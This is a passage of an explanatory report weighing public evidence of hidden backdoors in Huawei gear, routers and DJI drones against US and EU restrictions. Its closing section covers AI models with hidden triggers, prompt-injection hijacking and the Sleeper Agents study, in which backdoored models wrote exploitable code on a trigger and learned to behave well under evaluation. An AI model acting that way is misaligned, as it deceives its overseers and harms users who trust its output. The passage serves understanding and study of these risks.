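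Stefano Zanero, a computer security academic in Milan, told Bloomberg that the flaws had all the characteristics of backdoors, including a tendency to reappear in later versions. Huawei's explanation plausibly accounts for the service being there, because factories do have to configure routers, but it does not explain why the service could still be started after Huawei had said it was gone.

The service was deliberate, since Huawei admitted wanting it. Huawei's assurance that it had been removed is also fair evidence that it was undisclosed for a time. However, if Vodafone is right that nobody could reach the service from the internet, Huawei would have needed another way into the network to use it from Shenzhen. Nobody has produced evidence of a link to the Chinese state or of any use for spying.

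### The wiretap claim

In February 2020 American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks around the world through the lawful interception function, and had been able to do so for more than a decade. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said on the record that Huawei had "the capability secretly to access sensitive and personal information" in systems it sold and maintained, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US says it has proof Huawei can spy on governments* (2020). He repeated the claim at a public event that evening without offering evidence, according to SecurityWeek.

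No one disputed that the function existed. Officials accused Huawei of secretly keeping its own access to it, without the carriers' knowledge. If true, this would satisfy the first three steps of evidence. But The Register's *Uncle Sam* (2020) noted that officials declined to say whether they had ever seen Huawei use this access. They also published no technical detail that an engineer could check.

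Huawei replied that it built the interface to the same international standards as its competitors, and that only carriers' own vetted staff operated it, on the carriers' premises. It also said that no employee was "allowed" to enter a network without the carrier's explicit approval, which left open whether an employee could do so by breaking the rule. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, argued in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks* (Lin, 2020) that the company had in effect conceded that it could access networks secretly. Huawei later made a stronger denial to The Register, saying it could not bypass carriers' controls and take data undetected.

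According to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*, the United States showed its intelligence to Britain and Germany in late 2019. In January 2020 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on a confidential German foreign ministry paper that treated the American material as proof that Huawei cooperated with Chinese security agencies. That same month, Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. British officials presumably either found the intelligence unconvincing or thought the risk manageable, so the secret evidence may not have been decisive.

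An interception function is dangerous even when the manufacturer is innocent. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders hijacked the interception function in Vodafone Greece's network and tapped about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The equipment came from Ericsson, a Swedish company that nobody accused of taking part.

### The Australian update

The allegation that goes furthest was published in December 2021. Bloomberg reported, citing former national security officials, that Australian intelligence had detected an intrusion into the country's telecoms systems in 2012. According to the report, it began with a seemingly normal software update from Huawei containing malicious code that recorded traffic, sent it to China, and deleted itself after a few days. Australian officials reportedly concluded that Chinese spies had infiltrated the ranks of the technicians who maintained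 the equipment. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior managers knew.

If the account is accurate, a state used a manufacturer's ordinary update channel for spying, and a search of the equipment before or after those few days would have found nothing. The case would also satisfy every step of evidence. Huawei and the Chinese government denied it, the Australian and American agencies would not discuss it, and nobody has published the code. The public evidence is therefore several former officials' recollections of a briefing, which is stronger than a rumour but much weaker than Claroty's teardown of the Contec monitor or the Polish hackers' work on the trains. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018.

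### How the Covered List works

The Covered List comes from the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* sets two conditions that equipment must meet to be listed.

The first is a finding that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The FCC cannot make this finding itself. It must come from an interagency body with security expertise, the Commerce Department acting under a 2019 executive order, a national security agency, or a 2018 defence spending law in which Congress had already named certain companies. Once a finding exists, the FCC must add the equipment. If the responsible body reverses the finding, the FCC must remove the equipment unless another finding still applies.

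The second condition is that the equipment can redirect or see users' data, let someone disrupt a carrier's network remotely, or pose an unacceptable risk in some other way. Practically any router or base station meets this condition, and the last alternative more or less repeats the first condition. The law does not require anyone to have found a hidden function.

Congress had named all five companies on the first list, published in March 2021, in the 2018 law, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Publication of the List* (2021). The list covered telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE generally, but equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only for certain uses, such as public safety and guarding government buildings.

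At first, a listing had modest effects. Carriers could not spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and small carriers could apply for money to replace it. Congress provided $1.9 billion for the replacement programme, but carriers needed nearly $5 billion, and Congress added about $3 billion more in December 2024. Many of Huawei's customers were rural carriers. CNN reported in 2022 that the FBI believed Huawei equipment on masts near military bases in the Midwest could capture or disrupt military communications, including those of the nuclear forces. CNN's sources did not say that the equipment had done so.

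The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 strengthened the list by requiring the FCC to stop approving equipment on it. The FCC adopted the rule in November 2022. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, said the agency had never before voted to refuse authorisation on national security grounds, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import authorizations banned for telecom equipment deemed risky to national security*. The rule allowed models that had already been approved to stay on the market.

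The FCC has been closing that gap. In June 2026 it moved to extend the import ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment, as Deng (2026) reported in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear*. Since 13 October it has also refused any company's devices if they contain certain components made by a listed company. The first two devices refused were a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to Smalley (2026) in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*. The FCC pointed out that HiSilicon markets its chips for surveillance and advertises built-in face detection. Carr, by now the FCC's chairman, called the devices potential spyware, but the face detection the FCC cited is advertised rather than hidden.

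### Routers from every country

On 23 March 2026 the FCC added consumer routers made in any foreign country to its Covered List. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) notes that the change was drastic because nearly all home routers come from abroad. The security agencies defined production to include any major stage of development or manufacturing, so a foreign-designed router assembled in the United States may still be banned.

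Households can keep their routers, and shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved. At first the FCC allowed updates to those models only until 1 March 2027, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*. A manufacturer can ask the defence or homeland security department for a *conditional approval*, which exempts a product after officials examine the company's ownership, supply chain and manufacturing.

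The FCC (2026) gave two grounds in its fact sheet. The first was that dependence on foreign routers was a weakness in the supply chain that could disrupt the economy and national defence. The second was that foreign-made routers posed a severe cybersecurity risk. The FCC said attackers had used security gaps in these routers to spy on and disrupt American networks, and that such routers had been "involved" in three Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

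The second ground is accurate but limited. Flax Typhoon, for example, controlled more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other consumer devices before the FBI broke up its network in September 2024. But if almost every home router is foreign-made, almost any attack that uses home routers will involve foreign ones, and the figures can't show whether American-made routers would have been more secure. Many of the routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked carried American brands. In its published grounds, the FCC does not accuse any router manufacturer of planting anything, so the evidence remains at the first step.

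The company most often accused is TP-Link, which began in Shenzhen in 1996. It split in two, and TP-Link Systems, based in Irvine, California, now sells the brand's routers in the United States. In August 2024 the leaders of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate TP-Link. That October Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers were guessing passwords through a network of hijacked routers, most of them made by TP-Link. The Wall Street Journal later reported that three departments were investigating TP-Link and put its share of the American home and small-business market at about 65 per cent, a figure the company disputes. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that several agencies supported a Commerce Department proposal to ban its products.

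TP-Link says that it is an American company with no controlling Chinese owner, that it makes its routers for the American market in Vietnam, and that hackers exploit every brand. Microsoft's finding is consistent with both this defense and the accusation, because popular routers with unpatched flaws will be common in a network of hijacked devices whoever made them. The critics' stronger argument is that TP-Link still has staff and engineering work in China, and the government there could pressure them. Nobody has published evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a TP-Link router. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved the proposed ban ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The general router listing followed a month later and treats TP-Link's new foreign-made models like everyone else's, so the government has not had to prove anything about TP-Link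 in particular.

### Europe's rules on high-risk suppliers

In January 2020, European Union governments and the European Commission agreed on an initial set of recommendations, the *5G toolbox*. It recommended that countries assess each supplier and keep high-risk ones out of the core and other sensitive parts of their networks. The assessment covers the quality of a supplier's products and the likelihood that a foreign government will interfere with the company, based on its ownership, its ties to the state and the laws that apply to it. A supplier can therefore be high-risk even if its products have no flaws.

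Countries applied the advice unevenly. In June 2023 the Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers, but only ten of the 27 members had restricted such companies by then. Sweden excluded both from its 5G networks in 2020. Germany agreed with its carriers in 2024 that they would remove Chinese components from the 5G core by the end of 2026, and Chinese management software from the rest of the network by the end of 2029. Spain, by contrast, used Huawei equipment to store recordings of police wiretaps, which led senior American politicians to ask whether it was safe to share intelligence with Spain.

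In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make restrictions compulsory through a revised Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, the Commission could designate countries of concern and list high-risk suppliers from them, and mobile carriers would then have 36 months to remove those suppliers' key components. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal, and until a law takes effect each country decides for itself. Huawei objected that the plan would judge suppliers by their country of origin instead of by facts and technical standards. That is true of part of the plan, though the Commission would reply that the laws of a supplier's home country are also relevant facts.

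Britain gave ministers similar powers in its Telecommunications (Security) Act of 2021, and in 2022 they used them to make the 2027 deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks legally binding.

### The Salt Typhoon objection

In the autumn of 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the biggest American carriers. By December the White House had counted nine affected carriers. The hackers took the call records of a very large number of people, many of them in the Washington area, and listened to some conversations. They reportedly targeted the phones of Donald Trump and his running mate JD Vance, and got into systems that carriers use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025 the FBI had identified victims in 80 countries.

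American officials had warned that Huawei would make almost exactly this possible, but it happened in networks that had largely kept Huawei out. The hackers used known flaws and stolen passwords. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen allied countries published an advisory listing the weaknesses involved, in products from the American companies Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Fixes had been available for all of them. Critics conclude that the restrictions have taken attention and money from ordinary security. They argue that banning Chinese vendors does little if Chinese intelligence can get in without them.

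Defenders of the restrictions reply that Salt Typhoon settles the question of intent. It is now hard to doubt that the Chinese state wants to listen to American calls, and that it would readily do so through the company maintaining the network if it could give that company orders. A manufacturer's access would also be more useful than a hacker's. Salt Typhoon had to find unpatched machines one carrier at a time, and it left traces that investigators eventually followed, whereas an instruction sent through a vendor's update channel might look like routine maintenance. A carrier can remove a hacker by changing its passwords and patching its routers, but it would find it harder to remove the company that supplies the patches.

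A hostile vendor would be worse than a hacker, so the hack does not make the restrictions pointless. But the value of removing a vendor depends on what the attacker would do next. If the attacker can get most of the same information through an old Cisco flaw, removing the vendor gives less protection than the restrictions' supporters tend to imply. The extra protection is probably greatest against a sudden shutdown of many networks at once, which would be harder to arrange through scattered break-ins than through one manufacturer's updates.

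How much the restrictions help also depends on whether governments make carriers secure their networks. In January 2025 the FCC responded to the Salt Typhoon hack by ruling that carriers had a legal duty to protect their networks against intruders. In November 2025, under Carr, it withdrew the ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective and saying that carriers had already agreed to improve their defences. Salt Typhoon was one of the stated reasons for the router listing four months later, but the listing covers home routers, and the hackers had mainly targeted the large routers inside carriers' networks.

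## Drones: the evidence behind the restrictions

The FCC restricted routers from every foreign country in March 2026, following a pattern it had set with drones three months earlier. On 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their main components to the Covered List, together with the other communications and video equipment of two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel. DJI, founded in Shenzhen in 2006, is the world's largest drone maker, and by most estimates it made the great majority of the drones Americans were flying. Its American customers include police and fire departments, power companies, farmers and hobbyists.

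### The determination of 21 December 2025

The FCC acted on a determination it had received the day before from a group of security agencies convened by the White House. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the determination. The agencies concluded that foreign-made drones posed an unacceptable risk unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security decided otherwise about a particular drone or class of drones.

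Only part of the determination concerns hidden or remote control. The agencies made six claims of that kind.

| Claim | Source the agencies cite | Finding or possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made drones and parts could allow lasting surveillance, data theft and "destructive operations" over the United States | None | Possibility |
| People can use foreign-made drones to collect sensitive data or gain unauthorised access, and can disable the drones at will through software updates | Guidance on Chinese drones that CISA issued in January 2024, and a CISA web page | Possibility |
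| Some foreign governments can compel companies to hand over live images and location data, or to change how a drone behaves through an update | The same CISA guidance | A legal power, with no example of its use |
| The United States has no assurance that those governments will not withhold updates, tamper with particular devices or subtly degrade their performance | None for the claim itself, though the agencies cite general advice on supply chains just before it | A lack of assurance |
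| Foreign countries could use the drones for spying, terrorism, attacks on infrastructure or disruption of supplies | None | Possibility |
| Manufacturers could disable the drones of police and rescue services, coordinate swarms of privately owned drones, or use the data for surveillance | None | Possibility |

The agencies did not report that anyone had tested a drone, found a concealed function or caught a manufacturer misusing its access. The published text reaches the first step of evidence at most.

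The agencies left out the best public evidence for that step, which is that DJI can ground or fence in drones that take its updates and has said so openly. In August 2017, after some of its small Spark drones lost power in the air, DJI told owners to install new firmware by 1 September or the drones would no longer take off. For years, its software also kept drones away from airports and other sensitive sites. In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its drones. DJI replied that it could set up a no-fly zone over the whole country if the government formally asked, but warned that the zone would restrict all users, not only Russian forces, and would not reach every drone. These controls are not a backdoor, but they show that a government's worry about a kill switch has a basis in what DJI can already do.

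The claim that a manufacturer could use its customers' drones as a swarm of weapons needs much more support. The manufacturer would have to connect to thousands of drones at once, then start and steer them, even though drones are usually switched off in a case. Nobody has published evidence that DJI or any other maker could do this.

The January 2024 guidance supports only some of the conclusions the agencies drew from it. CISA and the FBI wrote it for companies that run power plants, pipelines and similar infrastructure, and reported no drone tests. They pointed to Chinese laws that give the government access to data held by companies, and warned that updates controlled by a Chinese company could add new ways of collecting data without the user's knowledge. They recommended buying drones with security designed in, keeping them off the main company network and checking firmware. They were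 mostly concerned with spying, so the guidance is fairly weak support for the idea that drones could be disabled at will.

The guidance is about Chinese drones, but the determination covers drones from France, Switzerland and Taiwan on the same terms. The agencies named no law in those countries that would let a government take over a drone.

### Drone attacks and American factories

Much of the rest of the determination is about attacks by the people flying the drones. The agencies mentioned cartels that smuggle fentanyl, deliveries of contraband to prisons, unidentified flights over military bases, and the damage that cheap commercial drones have done in Ukraine and Gaza. They were especially concerned about the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics.

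These dangers are well documented, but they have little to do with the manufacturer. A smuggler who flies a DJI drone across the border uses its ordinary functions, and an American drone with the same range would work as well. Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases also depended little on who made the drones. A ban might eventually make cheap, capable drones scarcer, but the December listing still allowed people to fly the drones they owned and shops to sell approved models.

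The agencies' other argument is industrial. They wrote that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States" because the country could not rely on foreign suppliers in a war. The evidence for this is stronger than anything in the determination about hidden functions. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the best-known American drone maker, and cut it off from its battery supplier, which required no access to Skydio's drones. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone.

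The industrial argument also explains why the ban covers even Swiss drones, which fear of Chinese backdoors alone would not. A government that wants drones made in American factories has reason to keep out all foreign ones. But that reason would apply equally to a foreign drone that engineers had proved harmless, so a ban based on it is not evidence about whether a drone is safe.

### The review that Congress ordered

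In December 2024, a year before the listing, Congress passed the annual defence law. Section 1709 gave a national security agency one year to determine whether DJI's and Autel's equipment posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency made a determination in time, the equipment would go on the Covered List automatically.

In March 2025, DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, wrote to five senior officials to say that the company would welcome an investigation of its products. According to DJI's *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing, none of them answered, and as far as the company knows no agency specifically investigated its products. The determination, which arrived two days before the deadline, covers DJI by referring to the section of the law but does not name the company or discuss any of its drones.

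The government can say that it followed the law. Section 1709 requires a determination, but not laboratory tests or a hearing for the company. The FCC reasoned that a joint finding by several agencies satisfied the requirement for a finding by one. Agencies may also have examined DJI's products in secret, as they certainly did in earlier years. But because the ban takes effect even if no agency carries out the review, agencies have little reason to do the work, and outsiders cannot learn much from the result.

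The evidence supports the ban least well for DJI's products other than drones. The section covers communications and video equipment generally, and the FCC set aside authorisations for 14 DJI products that it had approved in the previous 30 days. By DJI's count, nine of them were not drones, so the agencies' arguments about airspace, sports events and swarms don't apply to them.

### Earlier tests of DJI's drones

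Several organisations tested DJI's products before 2025, and their results were more reassuring than the government's warnings. In 2018 Kivu Consulting, which DJI paid for its review, concluded that owners could control whether their photos, videos and flight logs went to DJI.

The US government then ran its own tests. The Interior Department, which used drones to watch wildfires and survey land, spent more than a year evaluating "Government Edition" versions of two DJI models that were meant to keep data on the device. In 2019 it reported no sign that data was leaving the system. Idaho National Laboratory tested the same edition for the Department of Homeland Security that year and found no major areas of concern about data leaks. The Interior Department still grounded most of its drones a few months later, citing the broader risk of foreign-made equipment. The tests are more credible because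 DJI did not pay for them, but they covered an edition that ordinary customers could not buy.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, tested three DJI models in 2020 for PrecisionHawk, an American drone services company. It found no evidence that the drones sent data to DJI or to China. A Pentagon summary leaked in the summer of 2021 reported finding no malicious code in two of DJI's Government Edition models and recommended them for government use. The Pentagon responded that the release was unauthorised and that it still considered DJI's products a potential threat.

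Other researchers were more critical. In July 2020 the French company Synacktiv and the American company GRIMM reported that DJI's main Android app could download and install software from DJI's own servers, bypassing the checks in Google's app store. GRIMM said that an unnamed supplier of defence and public safety technology had asked for its work. DJI said the feature replaced hacked copies of the app, which some hobbyists were using to get around flight limits. Nobody showed that DJI had used it for anything else. But DJI built the feature deliberately and few users can have known about it, so it ranks higher on the steps of evidence than anything in the 2025 determination.

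In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre in Germany published 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones. An attacker who controlled the pilot's phone could have used some of them to crash the drone in flight. The researchers also showed that the drones broadcast the pilot's position without encryption, which DJI had earlier denied. DJI fixed the vulnerabilities before publication, and the researchers did not allege that DJI had planted them.

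### The OnDefend assessment

The most recent of these tests ran from 21 October 2025, two months before the ban, to 13 March 2026, almost three months after it. *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) reports the results of the test, which the Florida security company OnDefend carried out under rules that DJI had authorised. OnDefend examined two units each of the Air 3S, a consumer drone, and the Matrice 4E, a professional one, along with their controllers and apps. It bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the professional ones from a dealer's existing stock, which gave DJI little opportunity to supply specially prepared machines.

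The testers recorded network traffic before, during and after flights. They tried to intercept and decrypt it, and to break into the controllers. They scanned the radio spectrum with the drones off and then running, so any extra signal would stand out. Finally, they took the drones apart, used very small antennas to trace each signal to the component that produced it, and compared the circuit boards for signs of tampering.

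OnDefend found no critical, high-risk or medium-risk problems. It listed ten low-risk findings, such as login tokens that stayed valid too long and weak encryption settings, and 13 observations, which it defines as behaviour that falls short of a vulnerability. DJI fixed one problem during the test, a default Wi-Fi password that drones shared, and said it was working on the others. OnDefend reported no hidden backdoors and no practical way to hijack the drones or turn them into weapons. It wrote that there was "no evidence" of backdoors in one place and "no clear evidence" in another, which may only be loose drafting.

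All the traffic went to addresses in the United States. Some of those addresses belonged to content delivery networks associated with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, and OnDefend advised DJI to move services to infrastructure that was more clearly American. As with the DJI Romo vacuum, an American address does not show who can read the data sent to it.

Drone pilots can turn on Local Data Mode, a setting meant to keep data off the internet. OnDefend found that it stopped the flight app from sending users' data, but the controller's operating system and other apps could still connect to the internet. The testers therefore advised anyone who needed complete isolation to disconnect the controller as well.

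Two of the smaller findings could have made alarming headlines. Some of the drones' radio emissions did not appear in DJI's filings with the FCC, and the drones contained antenna parts for a 4G mobile accessory. The testers traced the emissions to electrical by-products of the ordinary control signal, and recommended that DJI leave the antenna parts out of drones for the American market. An unnamed official might have spoken of undocumented cellular hardware, as the sources for the 2025 inverter story did, but here a named company said which product it opened and what it found.

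OnDefend's assessment might well have missed a dormant shutdown function that sent nothing and waited for a signal. Its published methods include taking apart the code of the apps, but for the firmware inside the drone OnDefend describes only an inventory of images and versions. The company warned that a single assessment "cannot accurately measure security and data privacy into the future", and recommended a full test for every new version of the hardware and firmware. It sells such tests, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the advice makes sense because an update can change the code that was tested.

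### The dispute over the tests

Supporters of the restrictions object, first, that DJI has too much influence over the tests. DJI paid for Kivu's work and authorised OnDefend's, and OnDefend does not say who paid for its own. The public version of OnDefend's assessment also omits the section with technical details, so other engineers can't repeat the work. These are fair reasons to read DJI's announcements cautiously, but they don't explain why tests by the Interior Department, Idaho National Laboratory and the Pentagon also found no data going to China.

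Their better objection is that no test can rule out a harmful update that the Chinese government orders later. A laboratory that tested four drones would also miss an update sent only to a particular police department or power company.

DJI replies that it has asked the government to do the testing, which would address the complaint about who chooses the testers. It also says customers can fly without an internet connection, and in 2024 it stopped American pilots from uploading flight records to its servers. Flying offline is a good answer for a careful fire department but a weaker one for a large fleet that needs regular updates, and most owners don't fly offline.

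The tests are therefore evidence against the claim, made by American officials since at least 2017, that DJI's existing drones secretly send data to China. They have much less bearing on the possibility of a future order from the Chinese government. The agencies have offered a legal argument for that possibility but no example involving a drone.

### Exemptions

The FCC began to narrow the drone listing within weeks. In January 2026, on the Pentagon's advice, it exempted drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of vetted models and drones that qualify as American under federal purchasing rules. Those rules allow foreign components to make up a minority of a drone's component cost, although the December determination had called foreign critical components an unacceptable risk. The Pentagon first set the exemptions to expire at the start of 2027 and later extended them by a year.

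A company can also apply for a conditional approval, which the FCC withdraws if the company doesn't follow an agreed plan to move production to the United States. That condition makes sense for building up American industry. Moving a factory doesn't by itself make the software safer, although it puts more of the company within reach of American law.

In June 2026 the FCC (2026) exempted toy drones, after the Pentagon found that they lacked the ability to pose a serious risk. To qualify, a drone must meet twelve criteria. It can weigh no more than 150 grams, fly for no more than ten minutes, and travel no more than 100 metres from its pilot. It may not have a camera, a microphone, satellite navigation or any connection to the internet or a phone app, and the maker must market it as a toy.

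Most of these limits fit the concern about hidden control unusually well. A drone with no camera can't film, and one with no network connection can't receive orders from abroad, so a drone with neither is of almost no use to a foreign government, wherever it was made. But the last criterion excludes any toy made by a company that section 1709 covers. The FCC would refuse a DJI toy even if it were identical to an exempt one from another Chinese company. Since the two toys would have no technical differences, the rule must rest either on distrust of the company or on the wording of the law.

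### Models the FCC had already approved

The December listing stopped new models but let shops keep selling older ones. In July 2026 the FCC proposed two ways to close that gap.

On 17 July the FCC proposed stopping imports and sales of equipment from nine companies. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) describes them as suspected of selling DJI hardware under other names. On 10 August the FCC proposed the same for Anzu Robotics, an American company whose drones come from Malaysia. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), public sources suggest that the maker has an agreement to share or license technology from a company named in section 1709. Anzu answered the FCC's questions in a confidential filing. If a ban on DJI is justified, extending it to relabelled DJI drones is hard to object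 to, since a new label would not change who wrote the software.

The other proposal is much broader. On 21 July the FCC (2026) proposed to ban imports and sales of foreign drones that it called "military-grade", even if it had approved them earlier. It published the plan formally on 3 August and took comments until 2 September. A drone would count as military-grade if it had any one of seven features:

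- a take-off weight of 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more
- the ability to spray pesticides
- a thermal camera
- LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with a laser
- a docking station where it can land and recharge
- a design meant to carry military equipment
- the ability to fly in coordinated swarms, including for light shows

The ban would take effect 180 days after publication of a final decision, and people who already owned such drones could keep flying them. Drones for federal government use would be exempt.

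The proposal's evidence of risk is the December determination, to which the FCC said it would give particular weight. The determination relied on CISA's guidance for its main claim about updates, and CISA had reported no tests. None of the agencies added a finding about any product.

The seven features have little to do with hidden control. A laser sensor, for example, would not make a drone easier for its manufacturer to hijack. The FCC's reasons are mainly about what a hostile operator could do, such as dropping chemicals from a crop sprayer or finding people in the dark. The list has some bearing on spying, because a thermal camera or a laser map would make stolen data more valuable, but it omits ordinary cameras, whose pictures a spy would also want.

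The definition also covers drones that few people would call military. Popa reports that it would remove the DJI Air 3S and Mini 5 Pro from sale. The Mini weighs about 250 grams and uses its laser sensor to avoid obstacles. The Air 3S is one of the two models OnDefend tested. The FCC had tentatively concluded that the economic effects would be small because recreational pilots were unlikely to fly military-grade drones, which is hard to reconcile with these models. DJI called the proposal a "total reversal" of the earlier approvals.

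The law firm Pillsbury described the definition of "military-grade" as extremely broad. Timm (2026), a professional drone pilot writing in a gun magazine, points out in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* that search and rescue teams depend on thermal cameras. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports that even Skydio, which would gain from losing its main competitor, would not fully endorse the plan. The 98.6% figure is a poor guide to public opinion because people who fly drones for a living had the most reason to write in.

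The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, supported the proposal. FDD (2026) conceded that not every heavy drone was a threat, but argued that drones with military abilities and foreign ties deserved stricter scrutiny. It raised the "possibility" that such drones might offer a way in for sabotage, but did not say that anyone had found one.

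The decision to let owners keep flying their drones fits poorly with the argument about hidden control. If a foreign government could disable the drones of American fire departments, the danger would lie mostly in the drones those departments already have, and a ban on sales would reduce it only as those drones wore out. The FCC may have judged that grounding thousands of rescue drones would do more harm than letting them fly. That would be sensible, but it would imply that officials do not think a shutdown is likely soon.

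On 1 December 2026 Timm was still describing the rules as proposed.

### The court cases

DJI has challenged the listing at the FCC and in court, but neither challenge has yet produced a ruling on whether its drones are dangerous. In January 2026 it asked the FCC to reconsider. The next month DJI (2026) petitioned the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the FCC had exceeded its authority, ignored required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. The company says the listing could cost it more than $1.5 billion in 2026, about half of it from 25 new products that it could not launch in the United States.

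The FCC replied that the court could not hear the case yet, because a subordinate bureau had made the listing and the commissioners had not reviewed it. DJI objected that the FCC has no deadline for that review, so the agency could keep the ban in force and avoid the courts indefinitely. In April DJI asked the judges to put the case on hold for six months instead of dismissing it. This dispute over timing did not require the government to produce any evidence about a drone.

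Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, is separately challenging the FCC's power to restrict products it has already approved. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reports that appeals court judges in Washington did not seem persuaded that the FCC lacks this power. If Hikvision loses, the drone proposals of July and August will have a stronger legal basis.

DJI is also contesting its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Washington appeals court ordered a lower court on 14 August 2026 to reconsider the listing. The lower court had upheld it on unclassified material alone. The appeals judges found that the Pentagon had never publicly explained why it believed DJI contributes to China's defence industry.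 DJI stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

That may be the closest any court gets to the government's secret file on DJI. But the legal question is whether DJI helps China's defence industry, which it could do without hiding anything in a drone, so the judge could decide the case without considering what the drones can do.

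## AI models with hidden triggers

OnDefend's engineers could open a drone and trace each radio signal to a component. An AI model is much harder to inspect, even though several Chinese companies let anyone download their models. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, published all 671 billion of R1's weights, but reading them does not show whether a particular word will make the model act differently.

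### How a model can hide a behaviour

The hackers who examined the Polish trains could identify the lines of code that locked them, but a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text and computer code, has no such lines. Its developers feed it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly make small adjustments to its weights until its output is close to what they want. If someone slips in examples that link a trigger to harmful behaviour, the same adjustments teach the model that behaviour. The behaviour ends up spread across the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

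Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the attacker's goal as a model that reliably behaves harmfully when the trigger is present, hardly ever does so otherwise, and works as well as a clean model the rest of the time. Ordinary testing therefore reveals little unless it happens to include the trigger. The trigger can also depend on the software around the model, so results from testing a model in a chat window may not hold when the same model runs inside another product.

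Intent is even harder to prove for AI models than for ordinary software. An investigator who found a trigger would probably need the training data, or help from someone who had worked on the model, to learn why it was there. Companies that publish a model's weights seldom publish its training data. The original developer may also be innocent, since other people modify free models and upload their own versions.

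### Bias, censorship and poor security

People sometimes describe three other problems as backdoors. A *biased* model slants its answers for all users, for example by repeating a government's version of events. The slant needs no trigger, and users can notice it by asking the model questions. The problem is not limited to Chinese models. Uren (2025), in a security newsletter, accuses both DeepSeek and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's American company, of following a party line.

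*Censorship* looks more like a backdoor because it depends on the subject, and sometimes on the language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US standards agency NIST, found heavy censorship in the Chinese answers of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and much less in its English answers. But a user can see a refusal, while a saboteur would want the model to keep answering. Chinese rules also openly require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values".

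*Poor security* means that outsiders can easily misuse the model. In a hijacking attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page, and a model that reads it follows them. This vulnerability differs from a backdoor because the attacker supplies the harmful instructions during the attack, whereas a backdoored model already contains the harmful behaviour. In a public competition whose results CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Each model was hijacked at least once, so this kind of weakness is not evidence of a planted trigger.

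A model's files can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them. According to Matsuoka, the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Analysts can look for this code as they would in any other program, because it isn't trained into the weights.

### The Sleeper Agents study

Much of the concern about hidden triggers goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the American AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in their own models to find out whether standard safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code until a particular detail appeared in its instructions, then wrote code with exploitable flaws. According to Matsuoka's summary, vulnerabilities increased by up to five times. Without the trigger, the model behaved much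 like one with no backdoor.

The researchers then tried three methods that developers use to make models safer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a higher score for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them.

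None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, this gave a false impression of safety, since the model behaved well under evaluation but still behaved harmfully when given the real trigger.

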